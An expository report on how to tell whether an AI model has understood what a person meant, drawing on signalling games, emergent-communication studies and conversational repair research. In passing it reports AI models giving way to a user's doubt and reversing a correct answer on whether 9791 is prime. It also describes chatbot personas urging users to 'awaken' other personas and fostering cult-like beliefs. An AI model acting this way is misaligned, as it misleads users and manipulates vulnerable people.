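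| Mutual tracking: each can tell whether the other has understood | Each notices misunderstandings and corrects them; the system asks when a message is unclear and holds its position when the user is wrong | Misunderstandings pass unnoticed; the system gives way to any objection; it apologises and carries on as before |
| Speaker meaning: the system itself means what it says | The content explains the output across changes of wording and audience; researchers find an internal state that represents the content and drives the output | A preference for certain words explains the output whatever they convey; the only intention involved is the user's or the developer's |

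None of the four claims implies that the system has conscious experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that even the defence of speaker meaning in *Going Whole Hog* is neutral on that question. Whether a system is conscious would remain a separate question even if it put the meeting on the right day, caught the user's mistake about it and meant what it said.

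## Why repeated outputs are weak evidence

A shop manager asks an AI assistant to go through a thousand customer comments and pick out "the critical ones". She means the urgent ones, but "critical" can also mean disapproving. She hasn't read the comments, so she can't tell from the list which meaning the assistant used. To check, she pastes the same request into ten new chats, and all ten return the same forty comments.

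How much the matching lists should reassure her depends on how often a system that had misunderstood her would also return the same list ten times. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the ten lists would match with probability 0.95 if the assistant took "critical" as she did, and 0.80 if it didn't. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the ratio, so if she started at even odds (50 per cent), she should now be at about 1.2 to 1, or 54 per cent.

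A single well-chosen pair of comments would have shifted her belief much further. The thousand comments might include a furious complaint about the colour of a box and a cheerful note mentioning that a kettle gave someone an electric shock. A list with the shock but not the box might have a probability of 0.90 if the assistant looked for urgent comments and 0.10 if it looked for disapproving ones. That is a ratio of 9, so one run would take her from even odds to 90 per cent confidence that the assistant looked for urgent comments.

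She would also have learned more if the ten lists had disagreed. On the first set of figures, the probability of disagreement is 0.05 if the meaning is shared and 0.20 if it isn't. Disagreement is a quarter as likely if the meaning is shared, so an initial probability of 50 per cent that it is shared would fall to 20 per cent.

### Why more repeats add so little

The manager might hope to make up for the low ratio with more runs. If every batch of ten multiplied her odds by the same 1.19, ten batches would raise her confidence to 85 per cent.

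But multiplying the ratios is valid only if each batch gives a new chance to detect a misunderstanding. An assistant that takes "critical" to mean disapproving will do the same in the next chat, because the same model is receiving the same words. Once it has returned one list ten times, it will almost certainly return that list again, whether or not it has understood. The ratio for each later batch is therefore close to 1, and the total stays near 1.2 even after a thousand runs.

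Repeats are much better at ruling out errors that change from one attempt to the next. If a bad telephone line garbles a digit one time in ten, and all nine wrong digits are equally likely, the same wrong digit will come through three times running only about once in 81,000 sets of three. Three matching readings are therefore excellent evidence of the right digit, but misinterpretations are rarely random in this way.

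A language model normally picks each token partly at random. Developers can change a setting to reduce this randomness until the model gives nearly the same reply every time. This makes the outputs more alike without improving how the model interprets the request.

Outputs can repeat without shared meaning for several reasons besides a fixed misreading, and each suggests a different check. The wording may be common in the text that the system learned from. An earlier answer may still be in the model's input, because the chat is the same or because a memory feature carries material between chats. The user may also have supplied the answer. If the manager asks "You've picked out the urgent ones, haven't you?", she may get "Yes, these are the urgent ones" ten times, whatever is on the list.

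| Why the output repeats | What to change |
|---|---|
| Shared training text makes the wording likely | Compare the output with one from a party who never took part in the conversation |
| The same words produce the same misreading | Use a case in which the two readings lead to different actions |
| The model copies from the conversation | Start a new chat with memory off and nothing pasted in from earlier |
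| The user's prompt leads to the answer | Ask an open question, or lead towards an answer known to be wrong |

These explanations make repetition likely even when meaning isn't shared, which keeps the likelihood ratio low. They don't show that the system has misunderstood, since a system that understood the manager perfectly would also draw on its training text and might also repeat itself.

### Perfectly consistent and always wrong

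The philosopher David Lewis devised a simple game that shows how players can behave consistently and still fail. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) presents it through Lewis's own example from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, but can only hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere can prepare the defences, but can see only the lanterns. Both want the defences to match the route. The sexton follows a rule for choosing which lanterns to hang based on the route, and Revere follows a rule for choosing preparations based on the lanterns.

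If each rule uses both signals, there are four combinations:

| | Revere takes one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere takes one lantern as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | Right every time | Wrong every time |
| Sexton hangs two for land, one for sea | Wrong every time | Right every time |

In the two failing combinations, the sexton and Revere are each always consistent, so somebody watching only one of them would see a perfect code. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities, and points out that this information can be at its maximum even when the receiver always does the wrong thing. If land and sea are equally likely, the lanterns carry one bit about the route and one bit about what Revere will do. Yet Revere is always wrong when he follows them, and would be right half the time if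 he tossed a coin instead.

If the sexton hung one lantern every night, whatever he saw, he would be more consistent, but the lantern would carry no information about the route, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith note. Similarly, a chatbot that opens every reply with "Great question!" is consistent, but the phrase carries no information about the question.

Players who can learn from failure don't stay in the losing combinations. In one of the models that Skyrms describes, the sender has an urn for each state of the world, containing balls for the possible signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls for the possible acts. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn. After a success, each adds another ball of the colour just drawn, which makes that choice more likely next time. After a failure, they add nothing. In the simplest version of the game, with two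 equally likely states, this process leads to a working code with probability one. *David Lewis in the lab*, by Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, found that small groups of people playing such games also quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant. Repetition alone adds no balls in the urn model, and the manager who compares the ten lists only with one another, not with the comments, likewise learns nothing about success or failure.

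The same behaviour can also succeed with one partner and fail with another. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, simulated populations of 100 agents that took turns sending and receiving signals and could learn whom to approach. Some agents came to send signals using one code and interpret them using the opposite code. Two agents that do this in the same way always fail with each other, but each succeeds with a partner that uses the codes the other way round. Groups built on such pairings appeared in 87 per cent of 1,000 simulations.

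Agreement between two copies of an AI system is weak evidence that either one understood what a person meant. If a manager asks for the critical comments in a file and both copies misread "critical" as "disapproving", they will agree about every comment without identifying the ones the manager wanted.

### Whether anyone is using the signal

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) shows that one party can send informative messages while the other ignores them. The paper separates two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that a message is statistically related to something its sender has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that the message changes what the recipient believes or does.

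Lowe and colleagues found that a neural network's messages can match its actions even when no other network receives them. They trained pairs of small networks on a game in which both players choose an action at the same moment. The computer drew new payoffs at random for every round, and both players saw them and exchanged messages before acting. In the game with two actions each, the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action was 0.202, where zero would mean no relation, so the players seemed to be communicating. When the researchers trained new pairs but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the score was 0.198.

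In direct tests on the first set of pairs, changing the message had practically no effect on the recipient's choice in 89 per cent of rounds with two actions and 99.9 per cent of rounds with eight. The recipients had little reason to use the messages because they could predict the sender's action nearly as well from the payoffs they saw. The relation between message and action was a by-product of the design. The same layers of the network prepared both outputs, so a situation that called for a particular action also tended to produce a particular message. When Lowe and colleagues used a separate network for the messages, the score in the two-action game fell to 0.028.

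They also criticise a measure similar to the manager's test. Some researchers had counted it as a good sign if an agent's messages varied little for a given input. This measure detects neither signalling nor listening, and an agent that always sends the same message scores very well on it.

These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common. But their remedy, changing the message and seeing how the receiver responds, still applies. The test should change the message's content rather than remove the channel. Lazaridou and Baroni warn in their review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) that removing it proves little, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn even if they never used the channel to communicate.

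The manager can easily run the request again with "urgent" in place of "critical", and once more with "disapproving". If the list stays the same with "urgent" and changes with "disapproving", the assistant probably took her word as she meant it. If the list stays the same with both, the assistant is choosing comments on some basis other than that word.

A later paper, *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), calls listening in this sense "a relatively weak demand" and adds stricter definitions. Revere meets the weak demand if he responds to every change in the lanterns, even if he gets the route wrong every night.

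### The same words without a shared history

Two people who keep describing something in the same words may have settled on those words together. Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, asked whether matching words show that two AI agents have formed such a pact.

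The study used a matching task, in which a director describes an item and a matcher picks it out. The human data came from an existing collection of 42 pairs playing 3,288 rounds. Both players saw a board of 20 tangram pieces, abstract shapes that have no obvious names, and only the director could see which was the target. A correct choice earned a point and the players swapped roles, while a wrong one lost two points and the round continued. The same pieces kept coming up, so pairs could reuse their descriptions.

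For the AI version, Wang and colleagues put a two-letter tag on each piece so that the matcher could name its choice, and forbade the players to mention the tags in their descriptions. They tried three models. Llama 3.2 Vision could hardly read the tags, and GPT-4o often revealed the target's tag in difficult rounds, so they ran the experiment with GPT-5 (since superseded). In total, 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents played 905 rounds, and the agents had a memory of their earlier words and boards.

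The experiment depends on a control called a pseudo-pair, which joins one player's turns from a real pair to the other player's turns from a different real pair. Both players have described or identified the target in their own games, but never with each other. Wang and colleagues matched each round with one about the same target at a similar point in the other game, never more than two rounds apart. Where they could, they also matched the number of turns and whether the guess was right. This gave them 20 AI pseudo-pairs with 238 rounds and 21 human pseudo-pairs with 204 rounds. If two partners' words match because of their shared history, the match should be weaker in the pseudo-pairs.

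To count matches, the researchers grouped near-equivalent expressions, such as "the angular piece" and "angled form", and measured how often a player's turns in a round contained at least one expression the pair shared. The proportion of words the two players had in common would be far lower.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds ending in a correct choice | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | About one in five | 0.979 |
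| Turns with a shared expression, pseudo-pairs | Rare | 0.982 |
| Odds ratio, real against pseudo (95% interval) | 6.85 (6.51 to 7.20) | 1.26 (0.99 to 1.61) |
| Director's words, first to second description of a piece | 29.0 to 15.3 | 71.7 to 69.1 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a shared expression in the two conditions. For people, those odds were nearly seven times higher between real partners. For GPT-5, the interval for the odds ratio includes 1, so the experiment found no reliable difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.979 ÷ 0.982, or almost exactly 1, which means that a turn with a shared expression gives almost no evidence about whether two GPT-5 agents had ever played together.

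Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the high overlap. The agents draw on the same vocabulary from training, so the shape alone prompts similar words. They also write more than people do, about 59 tokens a turn compared with 7. A human pair settles on "the batman", while GPT-5 describes a lime-green three-pronged crown on a low rectangle with a notch, and some part of that longer description is bound to appear in another agent's.

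That second reason limits what the result can show about GPT-5. A score of 98 per cent can barely rise, so the overlap measure could hardly have detected a pact even if the agents had formed one. A finer count of the shared wording in each round did separate real pairs from pseudo-pairs slightly in the middle of the games. The better evidence against pacts is that the descriptions barely got shorter, although the instructions did not reward brevity, and that GPT-5's success rate fell in later rounds, when a shared history should have been most useful. Wang and colleagues answer that long descriptions could still have matched a real partner's more closely than a stranger's. That is true in principle, but the overlap scores were already too high to show it.

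The human gap may be somewhat exaggerated. The AI pseudo-pairs always described exactly the same piece, while the human pseudo-pairs described pieces with the same outline that could differ in colour or size, so their words were more likely to differ. This seems unlikely to account for a factor of nearly seven, especially as the human pseudo-pairs had slightly longer conversations and so more chances to match.

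Wang and colleagues list other limits. They tested one model on one sequence of 80 boards taken from a single human game. Each AI game ended as soon as a player mentioned a tag, so a piece was the target 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The people spoke, while the agents typed. The study didn't pair people with AI systems, which is the case that matters most for this report. Two copies of GPT-5 share all their training, so overlap between a person and GPT-5 might well be more informative. Testing this would require the same control, comparing the person's turns with replies that GPT-5 had written to somebody else. Even then, shared wording can't guarantee that two speakers have the same thing in mind, as Wang and colleagues say of their own measure.

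### Recurring symbols taken as contact

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users began to announce on Reddit that they had "awakened" an AI, or that a being had emerged in their chats. Adele Lopez (2025) read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, and reports in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that the personas had much in common. They wrote about spirals and recursion, signed off with strings of emoji and alchemical symbols, and often encouraged users to help other such personas "awaken". Lopez recorded 115 cases and estimated the total at between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

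According to IBTimes UK's *Has AI Just Sparked a New Digital Cult?*, symbols and themes that repeated across platforms led some users to form a community around ideas they believed had come from their exchanges with AI systems. A commenter on Lopez's post describes using a "personality sigil" to bring back the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. The commenter did this during a months-long episode in which they felt that the AI had a direct connection to their brain, and later called that way of thinking irrational.

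When the same sign keeps coming back in different chats, and even from different companies' models, a person may infer that somebody must be sending it. Testing that inference requires asking how likely the sign would be to come back if nobody were sending it.

Much of the recurrence came from copying. Users shared "seed" prompts designed to produce such a persona. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. From 10 April ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past chats, which users said helped their personas develop. The same persona appeared on several companies' models because users carried it across. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports transfers from ChatGPT to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. When users paste the same sigil into four models, the four responses are not independent evidence.

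Leading prompts also contributed to the pattern. TechRepublic cites reporting that traced it largely to long, personal exchanges in which users had begun to ask chatbots about their identity, consciousness or beliefs. Lopez found a few personas that opposed the spiral ideas, and they seemed to mirror users who also opposed them.

Lopez nevertheless thinks that the main themes arose independently in most cases. Her evidence is that users were upset to find what they had taken for private insights in other people's posts, and suspected theft. This is a good reason to think that those users weren't knowingly copying, but it doesn't show that their chats were independent, because most of the users were talking to the same model. GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases she found, and the sudden growth at the beginning of April followed an update on 27 March. Similar answers from one model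 to many people's similar questions are good evidence about the model's tendencies. A model that tended to write about spirals would produce the same symbols whether or not it had understood any of those people.

Selective reporting makes repeated outputs look more striking than they are. Lopez mentions a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users. With that many users, a coincidence that happens to one in a million each day would happen to 190 people, and they are more likely to post about it than people who saw an odd symbol once and never again.

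Lopez ran one small test of whether the symbols carried meaning. She gave several models a message made up almost entirely of emoji and other symbols, told them only that it was intended for an AI, and asked for translations. Several translations mentioned minds not being chained, and openness or connection leading to healing, but the details varied widely. Kimi K2 produced advice on keeping human imagination safe while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4's replies denied that the message had any meaning, though Lopez thought one of them exposed the denial as a lie. She concluded that something was getting across but that "the fidelity is rather poor".

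The readers' agreement may be even weaker evidence than that, because a picture of a broken chain suggests release to almost any reader, and a request for a translation implies that there is something to translate. More importantly, nobody had a record of what the message was supposed to mean, so the test could measure only whether the readers agreed with one another. Lewis's game would be an easy way to improve the test. One model would receive one of four ordinary sentences, chosen at random, and put it into symbols. Another model, in a separate chat, would try to pick the original from the four. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

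A user who believes that one continuing partner is present in every chat can run a similar check. The user picks a random word from a dictionary, tells it to the persona, and then asks for it in a new chat with memory off and nothing pasted in. A partner who remembered the first conversation could supply the word. If the persona recurs because of training, seeds or leading questions, it will produce its usual spirals and triangles but not the word.

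If a persona remembers nothing from earlier chats, its only personal common ground with the user is what the new chat contains. Its return is therefore no evidence that it understood anything the user told it before. This holds even if a persona can be the same in each chat without memory. Lopez leans towards a view of this kind, on which the persona is the agent and the language model is what it runs on.

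### When consistency counts for more

Shared meaning still requires consistency. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that everyone in a group follows and expects the others to follow, though they would all have been content with a different one if the rest had followed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. If one of them picks at random every week, the other can only guess. If one always goes to Luigi's, the other can learn to go there too. Lewis's final definition allows for occasional exceptions, but people can't share a code that has no regularity.

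The failing lantern pair also shows why consistency is useful. Because both men are consistent, either could correct the misunderstanding by reversing his own rule once somebody had noticed it. If the sexton instead chose his rule by tossing a coin every night, no rule of Revere's could do better than chance.

Consistency is much better evidence when the conditions change between observations. The assistant must then interpret requests consistently, and its output should vary with the interpretation. If the manager writes "the ones that can't wait" instead of "critical", the list should stay the same. If she changes the request to "the critical ones, I want to see who dislikes us", it should change. An assistant that matches the word "critical" to a fixed category will fail at least one of these tests.

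Evidence from varied tests can also accumulate, unlike evidence from identical repeats. Suppose the manager makes five requests, each of which could go wrong in a different way. The assistant acts as she meant with probability 0.9 on each if it generally understands her messages as she does, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, but if the five are roughly independent, the ratios multiply to about 19, which raises even odds to 95 per cent. Independence is difficult to achieve, since five requests that all depend on the meaning of the word "critical" are closer to one test than to five.

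Testing an assistant with new partners removes another explanation, which is that after months of work with one manager it may have picked up her habits from the transcript. If it also gives a dozen of her colleagues the comments they wanted, with no history to draw on, it probably takes the word to mean what people in that line of work generally mean by it. It probably learned this from text written by people like them. Shared training text was a rival explanation when the claim was that two GPT-5 agents had formed a pact. Here it explains how the assistant and the colleagues could share a meaning without ever having spoken, much as two dentists who have never met can both rely on the word "molar".

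## Telling a repair that shows understanding from one that does not

At a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. The engineer began pointing and said, "Most of 'em. This, this". The press officer said she meant the roads, not the shelters. The engineer said "Oh!", paused for eight seconds, checked that she wanted the closed ones, and started again with Broadway.

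In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) uses recordings like this one to explain how people discover they have misunderstood each other. The press officer could tell what had gone wrong because the engineer's first answer made sense as an answer about shelters.

### How a repair works

*Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) calls the three steps of a repair the trouble source, the initiation and the completion. Here the trouble source is "which ones", because it could refer to shelters or roads. The press officer initiates the repair by rejecting the engineer's interpretation and completes it by saying she means the roads.

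Researchers, including Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025) in *Negotiating shared understanding*, also classify repairs by who initiates them, who completes them, and where in the conversation they begin. First position is the turn that contains the trouble source, second position is the reply to it, and third position is the original speaker's response to that reply. The table applies this scheme to a message about Wednesday's meeting.

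| Where it starts | Who starts and who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First position | Speaker, speaker | "It's moved to Monday, sorry, to Friday." |
| Second position | Listener, speaker | "Forward, meaning later?" "Yes, to Friday." |
| Second position | Listener, listener | "You mean it's moved back, not forward." |
| Third position | Speaker, speaker | The listener says "See you on Monday", and the speaker says "No, I meant later, on Friday." |
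| Fourth position | Listener, with the speaker confirming | The listener says "Fine", the speaker says "So you'll have Thursday for the slides", and the listener says "Oh, you mean Friday." |

People mostly repair their own words. In studies that Goddard and Gillespie review, speakers repaired something they had said in 16 to 24 per cent of utterances, while somebody else made the repair in 3 to 6 per cent. A listener who spots a problem usually points it out and lets the speaker fix it.

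A repair can also stop halfway, when someone signals a problem and nobody deals with it. Goddard and Gillespie studied 3,750 Reddit discussions and found that 44.8 per cent of the initiations by other users received no reply.

According to Schegloff, a speaker making a third-position repair usually opens with "no" or "oh", often rejects the wrong interpretation ("I don't mean X"), and then says what they did mean, usually starting with "I mean". They may do this by contrasting the two meanings, rewording the original remark, giving specific examples or explaining why they said it. If the listener has mistaken the remark for a complaint and apologised, the speaker accepts the apology before correcting the mistake. The repair gives the listener a second chance to respond to the original remark. The press officer had better evidence that the engineer had understood when she heard "Broadway"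 than when she heard "Oh!"

### The last regular chance to catch a misunderstanding

Schegloff argues that conversation has a built-in way of exposing misunderstandings. People normally respond to what somebody has just said, so each turn shows how its speaker understood the previous one. The first speaker can compare that interpretation with what they meant and, if it is wrong, correct it in reply (third-position repair).

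If the first speaker misses the problem too, their next remark may still reveal it to the listener. In another of Schegloff's recordings, a civil defence director telephones Phil, the manager of a truck yard. The manager's son, also called Phil, answers and confirms his name. When the director asks about requests for trucks, the boy says "Oh you want my daddy". He has realised, in fourth position, that he misunderstood who the caller was asking for.

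After fourth position, conversation has no regular place for catching the misunderstanding. It may come to light if somebody returns to the subject, but that may never happen. Schegloff therefore calls third and fourth position together the last defence that the structure of conversation provides. A speaker can still deal with the trouble later, and Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* describes a rare case of this.

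One of Schegloff's recordings shows what can happen when nobody catches a misunderstanding in time. During the Vietnam War, a caller to a radio programme said that American troops were "there" under the United Nations. He meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam and told him to check the facts. By the end of the call they were almost shouting. They discovered that they had been talking about different countries only when the caller rang back after checking an almanac. Until then, every reply had seemed relevant, and each man had found it easier to believe that the other was ignorant or rude than that they had misunderstood each other.

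To make a third-position repair, a speaker has to recognise both that the reply rests on a misunderstanding and what the misunderstanding is. Another caller, whose driving licence had been suspended, told the same kind of programme that he worked in a driving school. The host seems to have taken him for an instructor and asked what he did at school. The caller couldn't see why anyone would ask that and could only say "Excuse me?" It took two more attempts before he explained that he wasn't an instructor. A successful third-position repair is therefore good evidence that the person who made it kept track of both interpretations. In most exchanges with a chatbot, the user makes these repairs.

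### How people use repair

For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families, including Lao, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener initiated a repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The count includes problems of hearing as well as understanding, but leaves out misunderstandings the listener didn't notice, including those the speaker corrected after hearing the listener's reply (third-position repair).

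The same three formats appeared in every language. An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without identifying it. A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", suggests an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or reject.

"Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but people tended to make the most specific request they could. In Dingemanse and colleagues' model, the chance of an open request such as "Huh?" was 39 per cent under ordinary conditions. It rose to between 76 and 78 per cent when there was noise, when people talked over each other, or when the listener was busy. After a failed first attempt, the next request was open less than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people try to reduce the two parties' combined work, even if this means more work for the listener.

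A specific repair request reveals more of what the listener has understood than a general one. "Who?" shows that the listener recognised a reference to a person, and "She had a boy?" shows the listener's whole interpretation. An AI system that replies "Could you clarify?" could have sent that reply to almost any message. If it asks "Do you mean later in the week, so Friday?", it has found the ambiguous word and shown which reading it is considering.

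The psychologist Patrick Healey gives repair an even larger role. As Förster, Romeo and colleagues (2023) report in *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, his running repairs hypothesis assumes that no two people ever understand exactly the same thing by a word. It holds that communication succeeds because people can detect misunderstandings and adjust to them as they talk.

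Much of the experimental support comes from a game in which two people in separate rooms guide each other through mazes by typed chat. In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, Mills and Redeker (2023) describe how players begin with phrases such as "the sticking out part" and may end up with coordinates such as "5, 7". Coordinates are shorter but easier to misunderstand, because both players can type "5, 7" and mean different places until they agree which corner to count from, whether to start at zero or one, and whether to count missing squares.

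Healey, Mills and colleagues (2018), in *Running Repairs*, used software to alter such chats as they happened. In one condition, it replaced specific clarification requests, such as "on the left?", with "huh?" or "eh?", which made the problem seem worse. Pairs in this condition moved to systematic, abstract descriptions faster. In the other condition, it replaced signs of understanding, such as "okay", with hesitant ones, such as "umm", which had no significant effect. The result fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that acknowledgements are useless, because the software only weakened them.

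An earlier experiment that Mills and Redeker describe had the opposite result. When the software inserted clarification requests that neither player had written, players used fewer abstract descriptions and fell back on visible landmarks. One plausible explanation is that "huh?" helps when it makes people work on a real disagreement about how to count, and otherwise just unsettles them. No single experiment has compared the two cases directly, so this remains an interpretation.

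In Mills and Redeker's experiment, software showed players text that their partners had deleted before sending, presented as a spoken-style correction ("the top square umm I meant row"). The model's estimated probability of a coordinate description was 0.34 in these pairs, compared with 0.02 in ordinary pairs, although both estimates were very uncertain. Yet the pairs who saw the corrections solved fewer mazes. Repair seems to help people develop a common system of description, but using that system does not guarantee that they will do better at the task.

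### Why a repair can outweigh many repeats

The shop manager with the ten matching lists still couldn't tell whether the assistant had taken "critical" to mean urgent or disapproving. Suppose she now finds the complaint about the colour of the box in the list and writes "No, not things like the box." She has told the assistant that something is wrong, but not what it is.

To put this right, the assistant must first notice that it took her request differently from how she meant it. It must then identify the word "critical" as the source of the misunderstanding, when the problem could have been the box, complaints about packaging in general, or the customer's tone. Finally, it must correct the list by dropping the other harmless complaints, adding the note about the electric shock, and keeping the urgent complaints already there.

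Suppose the probability of such a response is 0.7 if the assistant has worked out what she means and 0.05 if it hasn't, a likelihood ratio of 14. If she started at even odds, she should now be 93 per cent confident that it has worked out what she means. The ten matching lists raised her confidence only to 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. An assistant can repeat an answer without understanding the request, but it is unlikely to change the answer correctly without understanding, because most possible changes are wrong.

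A failed repair is also evidence. On the same figures, the assistant will fail to make the right change with probability 0.3 if it has worked out what she means and 0.95 if it hasn't, so a failure would lower her confidence that it understands her from 50 per cent to 24 per cent.

A good repair shows that she and the assistant interpreted "critical" differently at first and that they probably interpret it the same way now. If she had to correct the assistant's interpretation of every request, she would have good evidence that it could respond to correction, but little evidence that it usually understood her.

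It also matters who noticed the problem. The manager noticed that the list was wrong, so the assistant's success shows that it could use her objection, not that it would have found the problem without her. If the assistant had asked at the start whether "critical" meant urgent or disapproving, it would have detected the ambiguity itself. A third-position repair by the assistant would show even more, because it would have to recognise her misunderstanding from her reply. For example, if it recommended a "light" suitcase and she replied that she preferred dark colours, it could explain that it had meant the weight.

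### When a repair proves little

How strongly a repair suggests understanding depends on how likely the repair would be without it. *Performance without understanding* (Pütz and Esposito, 2024) examined conversations with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. That version has long been superseded, but the paper's examples remain a useful catalogue of repairs that look better than they are.

In one conversation, the user wrote "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT assumed that the violin had broken. Pütz and Esposito then tried several replies. When the user said that the bottle had broken, not the violin, ChatGPT apologised for the misunderstanding and correctly described a violin falling on a bottle. When the user said only that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, ChatGPT apologised again and correctly said that the bottle had shattered, but wrongly said that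 the bottle was what had been dropped.

The apology was the same whether or not the correction that followed was right. Suppose an assistant apologises with probability 0.95 when it has understood an objection and 0.90 when it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so an apology would raise the probability that the assistant understood from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. People also say "sorry" automatically, so their apologies are weak evidence of understanding too.

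The fuller reply about the bottle was only slightly more informative, because the user had supplied the answer. Pütz and Esposito point out that ChatGPT's replies reused the wording of the corrections. A system can turn "the bottle broke" into "It sounds like the bottle broke" without working out what "it" referred to in the first message.

ChatGPT's failure with one repair shows that its single success with a differently worded correction was not enough to infer a general ability to process repairs. Pütz and Esposito go further and argue from the same failure that the success was probably accidental. Their examples don't establish this, because people also succeed more often when a correction is explicit, and a handful of replies cannot show how often ChatGPT would have succeeded with either wording.

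Pütz and Esposito also showed how easily ChatGPT changed its answer when questioned. The user asked whether 9791 was a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT said that it wasn't, offering as proof that 97 × 101 = 9797, a different number. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it said that 9791 was prime. When the user asked "Are you now sure?", it went back to its first answer, with the same faulty proof. Someone who stopped after the second answer would have seen what looked like a successful correction. In a footnote, Pütz and Esposito add that ChatGPT later returned to the right answer and kept to it, and that they could not get it to accept false answers on every topic. Because its tendency to give in varied, one conversation cannot establish a general rate.

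A second guess can also be right by luck, especially when there are few options. If an assistant puts the meeting on Friday and the user replies "No, not Friday", Monday is the obvious alternative. An assistant that has understood might choose Monday with probability 0.95, and one that is just trying the other direction might choose it with probability 0.80. The ratio is about 1.2, the same as for the manager's ten matching lists. The manager's objection about the box was a better test because it allowed many more wrong responses.

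Sometimes the person does all the repairing. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied first-time users of a photocopier with a computerised help system. They worked in pairs and talked about what they were doing, but the machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. Sometimes users thought they had made a mistake when they hadn't. At other times they had made one, but the machine's next instruction seemed to make sense, so they carried on. The machine had no access to their talk as they puzzled over its instructions, and they had to discover and sort out any misunderstanding themselves.

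A chatbot receives everything the user types, which is far more than the photocopier had access to. But it doesn't receive objections the user never types, and a user who rewords a request without objecting until the answer looks right may make the exchange look smooth. The final answer is then evidence mainly of the user's persistence. Pütz and Esposito thought the best way forward was to teach people to communicate more skilfully with such systems. That could help users get better results, but it would also make those results weaker evidence of what the system itself had understood.

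### Five checks on a repair

Each of these failures suggests something to look for in a repair.

1. It names the trouble. The system identifies the word or assumption that caused the misunderstanding, preferably one that the person hasn't already pointed out. An apology alone does not do this.
2. It changes only what was wrong. The system corrects the mistake and anything that followed from it, and leaves the rest alone.
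3. It resists a false correction. If the person later makes a claim that the calendar, the transcript or simple arithmetic contradicts, the system points this out.
4. It lasts into later turns. The system still uses the corrected meaning after the conversation has moved on, without a reminder.
5. It carries over to new cases. When the same expression comes up in a similar request, the system interprets it as the person does.

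The false correction in the third check has to concern something both parties can verify, because people usually have the final say about what they meant. If someone says "By 'forward' I mean earlier", an assistant that insists they mean later isn't showing independent judgment.

For example, someone writes on a Thursday, "Next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days, same time, same room. Please update my calendar and tell Priya." The meeting was on the 16th at ten o'clock. The person means "earlier" by "forward", but the assistant takes it to mean "later", enters Friday the 18th and emails Priya. The person replies, "That can't be right, the board needs our figures on Tuesday." The reply doesn't mention "forward" or give the right day. Two assistants might continue as follows.

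| Check | Good repair | Bad repair |
|---|---|---|
| Names the trouble | Explains that it took "forward" to mean later, and that the Tuesday deadline only fits earlier | Says "You're absolutely right, sorry for the confusion!" |
| Changes only what was wrong | Moves the meeting to Monday, keeps the time and room, and sends Priya a correction | Moves the meeting to Monday but changes the time to nine, and leaves Priya expecting Friday |
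| Resists a false correction: "Monday's the 15th, isn't it?" | Says that Monday is the 14th and leaves the entry alone | Apologises and moves the meeting to the 15th, which is a Tuesday |
| Lasts into later turns: the person asks for an agenda after discussing something else | Dates the agenda Monday the 14th | Dates the agenda Friday the 18th |
| Carries over: "Thursday's review has moved forward a day too" | Moves the review to Wednesday | Moves the review to Friday |

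Both assistants moved the meeting to Monday when the person objected, so checking only the day would not have shown that one repair was better than the other. Priya would have been the first to discover the difference.

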